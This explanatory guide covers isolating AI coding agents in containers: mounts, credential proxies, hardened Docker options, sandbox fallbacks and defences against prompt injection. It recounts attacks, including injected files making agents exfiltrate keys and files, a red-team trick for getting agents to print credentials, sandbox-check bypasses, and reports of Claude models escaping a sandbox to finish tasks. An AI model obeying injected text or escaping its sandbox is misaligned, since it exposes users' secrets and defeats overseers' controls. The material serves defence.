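# Where container isolation helps AI agents: hostile input, research code and shared lab machines

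## What does a per-session container separate, and what stays shared?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network. A container is an environment in which the operating system gives programs their own limited view of files, processes and network connections. A person or a program creates a per-session container for a single piece of work and deletes it when that work ends. The container runs on a machine called the host. It is meant to reduce the agent's reach, which is everything the agent could read, change or contact if it went wrong. Security engineers often call this the blast radius.

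Without a container, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, runs on the user's own machine with access to that user's files, shell and network. The operating system checks the agent's commands against the permissions of the user's account, just as it does for commands the user types. On a typical developer's laptop, the agent can therefore reach every other project on the disk, any internal server the laptop can contact, and many stored credentials. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists the usual places for these credentials: cloud access keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, git passwords in plain text in `~/.git-credentials`, cluster credentials in `~/.kube/config`, and package registry tokens in `.npmrc`. An agent fixing a failing test needs only one directory, a language interpreter and perhaps a package server.

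### How the separation works

A container starts from an image, which is a read-only template. When a user starts a container, Docker, a common container platform, fetches the image if the machine lacks it, adds a writable layer on top, creates a network interface with its own address and starts the chosen program. Everything the program writes goes into the writable layer, so a second container from the same image starts with the image's original files.

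The separation comes from namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A namespace gives the processes inside it what appears to be their own copy of a system-wide resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. The important ones here cover mount points (which files are visible), process IDs (which running programs are visible), network devices and ports, and user and group IDs. The others cover the hostname, message queues between programs, clocks and the root directory of the control groups.

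Control groups, a separate kernel feature, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. This stops a runaway program from bringing the whole machine down. Docker notes that control groups play no role in preventing one container from accessing another's data.

A container with default settings restricts file access a great deal but outbound network access hardly at all. Suppose a user starts a container from a plain Python image and makes one project directory on the host visible inside it as `/workspace`. This is called a mount, and it can be read-only or writable. A program in the container sees the real project files under `/workspace`, but its home directory is the nearly empty one from the image. The user's `~/.ssh` isn't there, so no rule has to forbid opening it. A process list shows the program and the other processes in the container, but not the user's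 browser or password manager. Web requests still succeed, because Docker by default connects containers to outside networks through the host's connection.

Docker can map the administrator account inside a container to an ordinary account outside it, but only if someone enables this. By default, Docker removes most of the container administrator's special powers, such as loading kernel modules.

### What stays shared

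Every ordinary container on a host uses the host's kernel. When a program in the container opens a file or sends a packet, it makes a system call to the same kernel that serves everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls itself, and microVMs reduce it by having their own kernel. Docker warns that the default privileges and mounts may isolate incompletely, alone or in combination with kernel flaws, but on the same page it judges containers "quite secure" by default. Both statements are reasonable because the risk depends on the threat. An agent that deletes the wrong directory by mistake is very unlikely to escape through a kernel flaw, while an attacker whose code is already running in the container may search for one.

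Mounts matter more in everyday use. If the project directory is mounted as writable, the agent edits the real files, and deleting the container does not undo those edits. Docker does not limit what a user may mount, so one option can give the container full write access to the host's entire disk. A read-only mount prevents changes, but the agent can still read the files, and project directories often contain a `.env` file with API keys or a forgotten private key. The most dangerous mount is probably the socket through which programs control Docker. A program with access to it can start a new container with the host's whole disk mounted, so Anthropic treats access to that socket as access to the host.

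How much of the network a container shares depends on its settings. Traffic leaving the container is called egress, and the allowlist is the list of destinations it may contact. The agent can send anything it can read to any destination on that list. Containers on the same host can also reach each other unless someone restricts that traffic.

A credential keeps all its permissions when a user passes it into the container. If a token can write to all of someone's repositories, an agent holding it can too, even if the container gives it only a few files. Users can limit this access with narrower or short-lived tokens, or with a credential proxy, a program outside the container that adds keys to permitted requests so that the agent never holds them.

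A container also does not stop data from reaching the model provider. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another configured provider with or without a sandbox. A researcher who is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company therefore cannot let the agent read them, even in a container. The contract determines what happens to the data afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026 the company kept commercial customers' data for 30 days by default. It kept consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they had allowed training on it. Enterprise customers could arrange for no retention, though Anthropic requires retention by default for its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models.

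An agent that runs entirely inside a container needs a network connection to its model unless the model is in the container too. Data can leak even through that one connection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that at the time ran in a virtual machine. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits every function that the destination offers. A container with the same allowlist would also have allowed the upload.

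### The whole agent, or only its commands

So far, the agent has been running inside the container. Many setups instead leave the agent on the host and isolate only the shell commands it runs. Much of the agent's work is then not isolated, because it doesn't involve shell commands.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, is a process sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit a program's access to files and the network without a container image. It applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Other parts of the agent run outside it, including tool servers and hooks. Tool servers are programs that give the agent extra functions, such as querying a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points in a session.

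| Part of the agent | Built-in sandbox for shell commands | Whole agent in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Inside | Inside |
| Tools for reading and editing files | On the host, under permission rules | Inside |
| Tool for fetching web pages | On the host, under permission rules | Inside |
| Local tool servers | On the host, with the user's full access | Inside |
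| Hooks and helper commands | On the host, with the user's full access | Inside |
| The language model | At the provider | At the provider |

This can mislead a careful user. Setting the sandbox to deny reads of a directory stops `cat` from opening files there, but Anthropic notes that it does not stop the agent's own Read tool. It also says that the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the agent's web-fetching tool. The University of Vermont draws the same distinction in its August 2026 guidance for its Claude Code users.

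The gap is moderate for the file tools, which do not launch arbitrary programs and can be blocked from a path by permission rules. Those rules run inside Claude Code, so they depend on that program behaving correctly, whereas the kernel enforces the limits on shell commands. Tool servers and hooks deserve more concern than they usually get, because they are separate programs with all of the user's access. A tool server that will run any database query or read any path gives the agent a way around the sandbox.

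*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Tool servers and hooks are the larger gap, because they are separate programs with the user's full access, and a tool server that reads any path gives the agent a way around the sandbox."*

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Claude Code may also retry a command that fails in the sandbox outside it, in some modes without a permission prompt. Settings can change each of these defaults. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, sandboxed commands could by default write only to the working directory but could read almost the whole computer.

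Choosing what to isolate is separate from choosing the technology that enforces the isolation. Anthropic's sandbox runtime puts all of Claude Code behind operating-system limits, without a container. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, but any failure at startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic describes the loss of security as minimal, which seems fair for the code the agent runs but less obviously so for local tool servers, which Anthropic also moved to the host and now treats like any other software a user installs.

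When the whole agent runs inside the container, its login credentials are usually there too. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns that when Claude Code runs in a development container without permission prompts, a malicious project can steal anything accessible in the container, including the Claude Code credentials in `~/.claude`. Anthropic advises using these containers only with trusted repositories.

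### What "per-session" adds

A fresh container for each piece of work keeps leftovers from one task or user away from the next. Leftovers might be a tampered package, a changed configuration file or a saved token. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that a sandbox which persists across users lets one session contaminate another. The paper reports no measurements, but this claim follows fairly directly from how the writable layer works.

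The benefit depends on deleting the container. When the main program exits, the container stops, but Docker keeps it and its writable layer, and a user can start it again. Only removing the container discards the changes in that layer, and anything in persistent storage remains even then.

People often keep some storage between containers on purpose. Rebuilding a development container discards its home directory, so engineers would have to sign in again each time. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests mounting a named volume, which is storage that outlives the container, at `~/.claude`. That directory holds the login token, user settings and session history. If an attacker alters those settings in one session, the changes carry over to the next.

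A writable project directory can let an agent in a container affect the host. If the agent writes a hook into the project's Claude Code settings, the hook may run with the user's full access when the user next opens that project outside the container. Deleting the container doesn't remove the hook, because the settings file was never in the container's writable layer. It also doesn't retrieve data the agent has already sent.

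### Stating who or what might go wrong

Whether all this is enough depends on the threat model, a statement of what may cause harm and what the defence relies on. Five questions cover it:

1. Who or what causes the harm?
2. What do they control?
3. What do they want, or, if nobody intends harm, what could be lost?
4. What does the defence trust?
5. What would break that trust?

Podala Narasimha's paper gives a worked example for agents on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. It assumes that an attacker who gets instructions into the agent's input controls every later choice of tool. It treats the kernel, the container software and the policy checks as trusted, and the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It also covers harm that involves no attacker, such as a model error or a feedback loop.

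Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: a careless or malicious user, a model that errs or oversteps, and an outside attacker. The agent fixing a failing test runs in a container with one writable project directory and no cloud keys.

If the model errs, it can wreck the project but not the rest of the disk. This protection depends on the model not finding a way out, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

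An outside attacker who controls a web page or file that the agent reads might try to get the user's keys by including text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. This is called prompt injection. The container helps because the keys are kept outside it, but the agent could still read a key forgotten in the project directory.

These sources of risk can also combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told it to read the user's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise combined an outside attacker, a careless user and a model that did what its user appeared to ask. If Claude had been running in a container that didn't include `~/.aws`, it would have had no keys to read.

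A container restrains a malicious user only if someone else sets its limits, because the person who starts a container usually chooses its mounts. Docker advises letting only trusted users control its background service, since anyone who controls it can mount the host's whole disk.

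## How is a session container set up, used and thrown away?

The example is again the agent that fixes a failing test, here in a Python project. Its container should be set up carefully, because the agent works just as well with far too much access as with the right amount, so its behaviour won't reveal a mistake in the set-up.

### One session from start to finish

The user first chooses an image that already contains Python, the packages and the agent. A tag such as `python:3.11-slim` refers to whatever its publisher last released under that name, so two sessions a month apart may start from different software. A digest, which is a checksum of the image, always refers to the same image. An exact release number is a reasonable compromise. The code-hosting company GitLab uses one for its own agents. Its *fix* for images without administrator rights specifies version `v0.0.7`, which stays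 the same until a developer edits it. But a fixed image keeps its old security flaws until someone updates it.

Next, the user decides which files the container can access. This job needs only a copy of the project, so the user shares nothing from the home directory.

The container then starts the agent as an ordinary user. Anthropic prevents Claude Code from starting as the administrator on Linux and macOS when the user has turned off permission prompts. An ordinary account makes it harder to install system software. According to *Configure flow execution*, GitLab's default image runs as the administrator, so set-up commands can install system packages. GitLab also offers a hardened image that runs as an ordinary user, but projects that need extra system packages have to build them into their own version of the image beforehand.

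The agent now edits files and runs the tests, and Anthropic describes several options for storing its edits. A tmpfs is a directory held in memory, which disappears when the container stops. An overlay filesystem shows the agent the original files but stores its changes in a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then apply or discard. A volume keeps everything after the container stops. An overlay probably suits this job best, since the user wants the changes but should read them before applying them.

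When the tests pass, the user copies out the result, here a change to one or two source files. Copying the whole directory back is easier, but it also brings back any hook, startup script or tool-server setting that the agent wrote. If the workspace is a tmpfs, the user has to copy the result before the container stops.

Finally, the user deletes the container. Docker's `--rm` option does this automatically when a container stops, but Anthropic's example command doesn't include it, so anyone who follows the guide has to add it or delete the container by hand. The command also makes the container's own disk read-only, which leaves little in the writable layer to delete. But by default, Docker keeps a log of the container's printed output until the container is deleted, including any key the agent printed while debugging.

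Some environments take too long to rebuild for every task. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* allows rebuilding these on a schedule instead, such as weekly for a virtual machine, so that leftovers don't build up indefinitely.

### What each option in a hardened command does

The command in Anthropic's deployment guide tightens Docker's defaults with restrictions that matter mainly once a program in the container misbehaves.

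| Option | Effect | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes all of the administrator's special powers | A program changing network settings or mounting disks to extend its access |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Stops programs from gaining rights through helpers such as `sudo` | An ordinary process becoming an administrator |
| `--security-opt seccomp=...` | Blocks selected system calls | Attacks on rarely used parts of the shared kernel |
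| `--read-only` | Makes the container's own disk unwritable | Tampering with installed programs |
| `--tmpfs` for `/tmp` and `/home/agent` | Provides 100 MB and 500 MB of temporary space in memory | Leftover files, and running downloaded program files |
| `--network none` | Removes every outside connection | Data theft and remote control |
| `--memory 2g` and `--cpus 2` | Cap memory and processor use | One session slowing or freezing the machine |
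| `--pids-limit 100` | Caps the number of processes | A program that copies itself endlessly |
| `--user 1000:1000` | Runs the agent as an ordinary user | Misuse of administrator rights inside the container |
| `:ro` on the project mount | Makes the project read-only | Damage to the source files |

The mounts and the network setting provide most of the protection against an agent that merely makes mistakes. The options for administrator powers and system calls mainly guard against hostile code, but they have almost no downside, so there is little reason to omit them. Setting them all still achieves very little if the whole home directory is mounted.

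A few of the options have side effects. A custom seccomp profile replaces Docker's standard one, which blocks about 44 system calls, so a careless custom profile can give less protection than keeping the standard one. The process limit of 100 also counts threads, so a test suite that runs many tests in parallel can reach it quickly.

The temporary directories use the `noexec` setting, which makes the kernel refuse to run program files stored there. This stops a downloaded program but not a downloaded Python script, because the interpreter is stored elsewhere and only reads the script. The setting can also stop Python packages with compiled parts, such as NumPy, from loading from those directories, so packages belong in the container image.

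As written, the command suits an agent that reviews code. An agent that fixes a test needs to edit files, so the user has to replace the read-only project mount with an overlay or a disposable copy.

### How a read-only project exposes secrets

A read-only mount can expose secrets even when it works correctly and there is no attacker. Suppose a user mounts a project read-only for a code review, and the project contains a `.env` file with a database password. To find where the program gets its settings, the agent searches every file for `DATABASE_URL`. The search prints the matching line from `.env`, including the password. That output is sent to the model provider as part of the conversation, and it may also appear in the session log or the agent's review.

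Deleting the `.env` file may not be enough, because a key that someone committed and later removed remains in the project's history, inside the `.git` directory. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that the red team found tokens in git repositories, `.env` files, shell histories and the files where command-line tools save logins.

Anthropic suggests mounting a copy that contains only the necessary source files. For a git project, `git archive` quickly makes one by exporting the committed files without their history. The copy usually leaves out `.env`, because git ignores that file in most projects. It will still include any key committed to a current source file, so a one-minute search for keys is still worthwhile.

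### One request through a credential proxy

The agent needs a key to use its model, but the key doesn't have to be in the container. Anthropic combines `--network none` with a Unix socket, a special file through which two programs on the same machine exchange data. A credential proxy on the host listens on the socket, and the container has no other way out. A request to the model then takes this path:

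1. Claude Code sends the request, unencrypted and without the real key, to `http://localhost:8080`, an address inside the container. The variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets this address.
2. A small relay program in the container passes the request to the socket.
3. The proxy on the host checks the destination against its allowlist and can record the request.
4. The proxy adds the key, encrypts the request and sends it to Anthropic.
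5. The answer returns along the same path.

The agent could read every file and variable in the container without finding the key.

The more common method is to pass the key as an environment variable, a named value that every program started in the container inherits. This keeps the key off the disk, and NVIDIA considers it reasonable when only the user's own code runs there. It is riskier when an agent has a shell, because the agent can display the key by running `printenv`. NVIDIA's testers could often extract credentials even when network limits stopped them from sending data out. They led the agent through ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, pretended to discover that a credential was the cause, and had the agent print it in the chat.

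An attacker who copies a key can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it, but one who controls an agent behind a proxy can use the key only through that proxy and only while the session lasts. The proxy will still add the key to harmful requests unless someone has configured it to check what each request does, so the key still needs to have few permissions.

On GitLab's agent platform, projects can define a set-up script that runs before the sandbox starts, usually to install packages. According to GitLab's *security considerations*, the script's environment contains the access token of whoever triggered the task. Anyone who can edit the project's agent configuration can therefore run commands with a colleague's token, and any package code that runs during installation can read the token too.

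### Requests that the proxy cannot read

The path above works because Claude Code can send its model requests to the proxy unencrypted. Most other programs encrypt their requests before sending them. If `git` contacts GitHub through an ordinary proxy, the proxy can read the destination's name but not the encrypted request, so it can allow or refuse the connection but can't add a key.

One solution is to give the agent a tool that passes its requests to a program on the host. When the agent asks to push a branch, that program adds the login and contacts GitHub. The other is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, changes it and encrypts it again. This takes more work to set up because programs in the container have to accept the proxy's certificate, but the proxy can then handle any web service.

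Decryption also makes the allowlist harder to evade. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the destination name the program supplies, so a program can name an allowed site but reach a different one behind the same hosting provider. This technique is called domain fronting. The risk is probably acceptable for a test fix on a trusted project.

Programs find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but some ignore them. The built-in `fetch` function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, does so by default. In a container with ordinary network access, such a program would bypass the allowlist by connecting directly. With `--network none`, that connection fails because the proxy is the only route out.

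### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

In its January 2026 guidance, NVIDIA lists three controls it considers mandatory for coding agents. They are meant to defend against an attacker who has placed instructions in something the agent reads, such as a repository or a tool's output.

**Outbound traffic should go only to known destinations.** With unrestricted network access, an attacker can open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the victim's machine, or send out keys and source code. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, because a program can hide stolen data in the names it looks up. A container run with `--network none` can't make these lookups.

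**The sandbox should block writes outside the workspace.** A shell runs `~/.zshrc` whenever it starts, so an agent that can change this file can run commands later, outside its sandbox. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect code to an attacker's server, and a fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` may run in place of the real one.

**The sandbox should block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the workspace.** Hooks and the commands that start tool servers often run outside the sandbox, and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` influence every later session. If the agent adds a malicious hook and someone commits it, the hook reaches everyone who clones the project. NVIDIA says only the user should change these files, by editing them directly, and the agent should not be able to change them even with approval.

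NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because an agent program can check a command only before it starts. It may approve `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, but it doesn't control what those tests do. Limits in the operating system also apply to every program that `pytest` starts.

The guidance rests on the red team's experience and gives no success rates, so it can't show how much each control contributes. The July article offers some evidence that egress limits help. When an agent had strict network limits, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable but didn't rule them out. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* passes the same three controls on to the university's users.

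Anthropic's hardened container satisfies all three as long as the project is read-only and the proxy has a short allowlist. The configuration rule is harder to meet once the agent can write to the project, because `.mcp.json`, the `.claude` directory and `.git/hooks` sit among the source files. Anthropic's sandbox runtime automatically blocks writes to many of these paths, but on Linux it lists the paths to block when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent clones later. Anthropic advises users to review whatever the session created.

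A disposable copy is simpler. If the whole agent runs in the container, a hook it adds there can do no more than the agent's own commands can, and the hook disappears when the user deletes the copy.

The sandbox's own settings need the same protection. GitLab lets its agents write to `/tmp` but keeps the sandbox settings in a directory the agents cannot change. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* notes that a rule denying writes overrides one allowing them, so the settings stay protected even if someone later expands the list of writable directories.

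### Checking that the boundary is active

An agent that starts normally may not have the limits its user intended. If Anthropic's sandbox runtime finds no settings file in the usual place, it starts with strict built-in limits. If the file exists but is invalid, the runtime refuses to start. Both behaviors are safe, but Anthropic warns users, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded."

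It is better to test the limits from inside the container. For the hardened command above, these checks cover the main ones:

| Check inside the container | Result if the limit is active |
|---|---|
| `id -u` | `1000` (the administrator would be `0`) |
| `cat /proc/self/status` | `CapBnd` is all zeros, `NoNewPrivs` is 1 and `Seccomp` is 2 |
| `touch /workspace/test` | An error, if the project is read-only |
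| `ls -A ~` | None of the user's files from the host |
| `env` | No keys or tokens |
| `curl --noproxy '*' https://example.com` | The direct connection fails |
| `curl https://example.com` | The proxy refuses the request |
| `curl` with an allowed address | The request succeeds |

Testing an allowed address matters because a broken network connection would also make the forbidden requests fail. A script can run these checks before the agent starts and stop the session if any result is wrong. Asking the agent whether it is in a sandbox is less reliable, since it may not know. GitLab recommends running a test task that prints evidence of what it could and couldn't reach.

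GitLab's agents carry out automated tasks called flows on a runner, the machine that executes a project's jobs. Each flow uses a Docker image, and GitLab applies Anthropic's sandbox runtime inside it to limit file and network access. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that this works only if the image includes the runtime and the job can create the namespaces the runtime needs. Otherwise, the flow still runs by default, but without the sandbox. The job log shows a warning, but the project's allowlist has no effect, and the flow can contact anything the runner can.

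Hardening one layer can disable another. GitLab's hardened image runs as an ordinary user, so the runtime can create its namespaces only if the runner's host lets ordinary users create them. If an administrator has turned that off for security, the agent runs without its file and network limits unless the sandbox is compulsory.

GitLab chose this fallback so that flows would keep running. Requiring the sandbox can stop them, as an incident on 3 June 2026 showed. According to GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026), a change to the default configuration stopped flows from starting in new and uncustomised projects when the sandbox was active, because the sandbox's proxy couldn't handle a type of connection the new configuration needed. A company selling an agent service has an obvious reason to prefer a warning to a failed job, but a warning in a log is easy to miss when nobody is watching the run.

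The sandbox became generally available in GitLab 18.8. GitLab 19.6 added the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail rather than run without the sandbox. The owner of a top-level group can turn the setting on for every project in the group, and individual projects can't turn it off. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for unattended work should probably turn it on.

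Even then, the check only looks for a command named `srt`, which starts the runtime. A project's own image or set-up script can give that name to a different program, and a fake `srt` could run the flow with no limits. GitLab acknowledges that the setting cannot guarantee isolation in such projects. For jobs that run without the sandbox, it recommends restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. A firewall there also restricts traffic from a project with a fake `srt`, because the project's image and scripts don't control it.

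## Does a container help when the agent reads hostile input?

The attacker is an outsider who controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a submitted document, but has no account on the machine and can't give the agent orders directly. The user is honest and the task is ordinary. The attacker wants the user's files or keys, or wants to change what the agent does and reports. The defence relies on the kernel, the container software and any proxy on the host being trustworthy. The content can't be trusted, and the model can't be fully trusted once it has read that content.

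Such an attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

### Attacks on the program and attacks on the model

A file exploit attacks the program that opens the file. For example, a malformed font in a PDF can trigger a memory error in the PDF reader and make it run the attacker's code. The attack doesn't depend on the model, which may never receive the text.

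Prompt injection attacks the model instead. The PDF opens normally but contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white page, to send a certain file to a certain address. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a visitor's input as a command. A model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model can't reliably decide which instructions to follow based on where they came from.

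*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the person typing to the agent is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in material that the agent processes. An outsider mostly relies on indirect injection. Attackers can hide these instructions from human readers by putting them in a web page's code or in an image.

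After a file exploit, the attacker's code has whatever access the PDF reader had. It doesn't follow the agent's permission rules, and it can ignore the variables that point programs to a proxy. A container suits this problem because its mounts and network setting limit the attacker's code as well as the agent. Its restrictions on administrator powers and system calls make an escape harder, though a kernel flaw may still allow one.

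Prompt injection gets the model to misuse its normal tools, without initially running any of the attacker's code on the machine. No container setting makes the model less likely to follow the injected text. Limits on system calls are almost irrelevant, because the agent has to open files and send web requests anyway. The possible damage depends mainly on which files, network destinations and keys the agent has access to.

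Prompt injection can lead to a software attack, since injected text can lead the agent to download and run a program, but the two need different defenses. Updating the PDF reader closes a known file exploit. Pinning software versions and checking signatures also help, but Anthropic notes that this kind of auditing misses prompt injection. A document can pass every malware scan and still redirect the model, because the harmful part is ordinary text.

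### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for whether prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who writes some of that content can then make the agent fetch the private data and send it to them.

Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes the security company PromptArmor's demonstration of an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The attack was hidden in letters one pixel high on a web page that looked like a guide to connecting two pieces of software. It led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. A container with the same workspace and browser access would not have prevented this.

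Removing any one of the three breaks the theft, but each removal leaves a different agent behind.

**Without private data**, the agent may still obey the attacker, but it has nothing valuable to send them. An agent that researches public web pages in an otherwise empty container is roughly in this position. It can still return a false answer or misuse its network connection.

**Without untrusted content**, the outsider has no way to influence the model. This would be the best solution if it were available more often, but many agents are used entirely for reading other people's documents. People also misjudge which content is trusted. An inbox belongs to the user, but anyone can send email to it. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which Chhabra and colleagues describe, an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

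**Without outside communication**, the agent may read the secrets but can't send them out. Outside communication is the easiest of the three to remove with a container. Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen products and notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data left.

Removing the container's network connection does not fully close that route, because the agent's answer still leaves the container. Suppose a redirected agent writes a summary containing an image whose web address includes a stolen password. When the user's browser displays the summary, it fetches the image and sends the password to the attacker's server. Willison counts loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, as outside communication. Showing the agent's answer as plain text prevents the automatic fetch, though a user could still copy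 a link.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Instructions in a hostile document can still make an agent with no network access delete every file in a writable mount or recommend the wrong job candidate. So an agent that passes Willison's test still needs limits on what it can change, and someone should check its conclusions before acting on them.

### Summarising submitted PDFs in three settings

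Suppose a conference organiser asks an agent to summarise 200 submitted papers. One paper contains an injected instruction to send any keys the agent can find, along with the other papers, to the attacker's server. Another contains an exploit for the PDF reader. Suppose also that the model follows the instruction and the exploit works.

On the organiser's laptop, with no sandbox, both attacks can reach everything in the organiser's account. The redirected model can open cloud keys, private email archives and unpublished reviews. The exploit can open the same files without using the model, and it can change a startup file so that the attacker's code runs again later.

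In the second setting, the organiser runs the agent in a container but, as is common, keeps the default network connection and passes in the model key and a token for the submission website as environment variables for convenience. The folder of papers is writable. The agent can no longer reach the rest of the laptop, which is a large improvement. But private data, untrusted content and outside communication are all still present. The attacker can take the model key, the token and all 200 papers, and can use the token to do anything the organiser is allowed to do on the submission website.

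The third setting follows the hardened command in Anthropic's deployment guide. The papers are read-only, the container has no network, and a proxy on the host forwards requests to the model and adds the key. The injected instruction now fails when the agent tries to contact the attacker's server.

| Harm | Laptop | Container with keys and open egress | Container with read-only papers and a model proxy |
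|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the organiser's other files | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Theft of keys | Any key in the account | The two keys passed in | No keys in the container |
| Theft of other submissions | Possible | Possible | No direct route, but the summary can carry text from them |
| Damage to the papers | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Attacker's program left behind | Possible | Gone with the container, unless written to the papers folder | Gone with the container |
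| Misleading summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

"Blocked" here means blocked as long as the attacker doesn't escape through the kernel and the proxy allows only a few sites. If the proxy also allowed a file-sharing site, the attacker could use it to carry out the theft.

The organiser can improve on the third setting by starting a fresh container for each paper. If all 200 papers share one container, an instruction in paper 17 can make the agent copy sentences from paper 80 into a summary or change its verdict on a competitor. Separate containers prevent this because the agent can reach only the paper the attacker wrote. This removes the private data as well as the direct connection, and requires only 200 container starts. It is probably the clearest case in which it matters that a container is per-session.

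The last row of the table is the same in every setting. If paper 17 includes a hidden request to call its results groundbreaking, the container won't stop the agent from complying. The organiser has to catch the request by other means, such as reading the papers that matter or comparing the extracted text with what a person sees on the page.

### Separating the reading stage from the network

Some tasks seem to need all three parts of the trifecta. If the organiser also wants the agent to email each author, the agent needs the papers, the authors' addresses and a way to send messages. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes splitting such a task into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and that content never reaches the networked stage.

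Sandlock is a process sandbox for Linux. It runs each stage of a pipeline as a separate group of processes with its own rules, and connects the stages with pipes, which pass one program's output to the next program's input. In the paper's example, the first stage is allowed to read a private directory and sends one file down the pipe. The second stage converts the text to capital letters and can't open the directory. An attacker who takes over the second stage gets only what came through the pipe. The kernel enforces these rules, so they don't depend on the model's judgment. Two containers with different mounts and network settings could enforce a similar split.

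For the PDFs, one stage would convert a paper to text, with access to that paper only and no network. This would contain the file exploit. Summarising is harder to isolate because the model that reads the text usually runs on a provider's servers, so the reading stage needs a connection to them. The organiser could run a model locally, or let a small program outside the stage send the text to the provider and return the answer, without giving the model any tools. A final stage could then send the emails.

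This works only if the answer that reaches the final stage is harmless. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe. If the reading stage passes on a free-text summary, the summary can contain the injected instruction, which can then redirect a model in the emailing stage. The organiser could instead allow only fixed fields, such as a topic from a list and a score from one to five. Such fields leave almost no room for an instruction, but they also omit most of what the summary would have contained.

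Anthropic describes the same difficulty with sub-agents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a task. A sub-agent can read untrusted pages and return structured facts instead of the raw text. But if the main agent trusts the result more because it came from its own sub-agent, text that an attacker injects through the sub-agent becomes more effective.

Sandlock also enforces whatever split its user specifies, even a bad one. If the user gives the reading stage network access because one paper links to a dataset, the protection is lost. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's file, network, process and memory limits, and all ten behaved as intended. These checks show that Sandlock enforces the limits a user sets, but they did not include an agent facing a real prompt injection.

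### How often the model resists

The PDF example assumed that the model obeys the attacker, but current models usually don't. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt them. These figures are for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

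A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it adds up for an agent that reads a lot of hostile material. If 1,000 hostile documents each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

This calculation shows why a low success rate doesn't guarantee safety, but 63% is not a forecast. It assumes that all 1,000 documents are hostile. If only 1% are, there are ten attacks and the chance falls to about 1%. And a "success" means only that the model did what the attacker wanted in the test. In a container without keys or a route out, the same success may achieve very little.

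The independence assumption is probably the weakest part. In a coding test reported in the Opus 5 system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 of the scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In another test in the card, where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all of those roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios.

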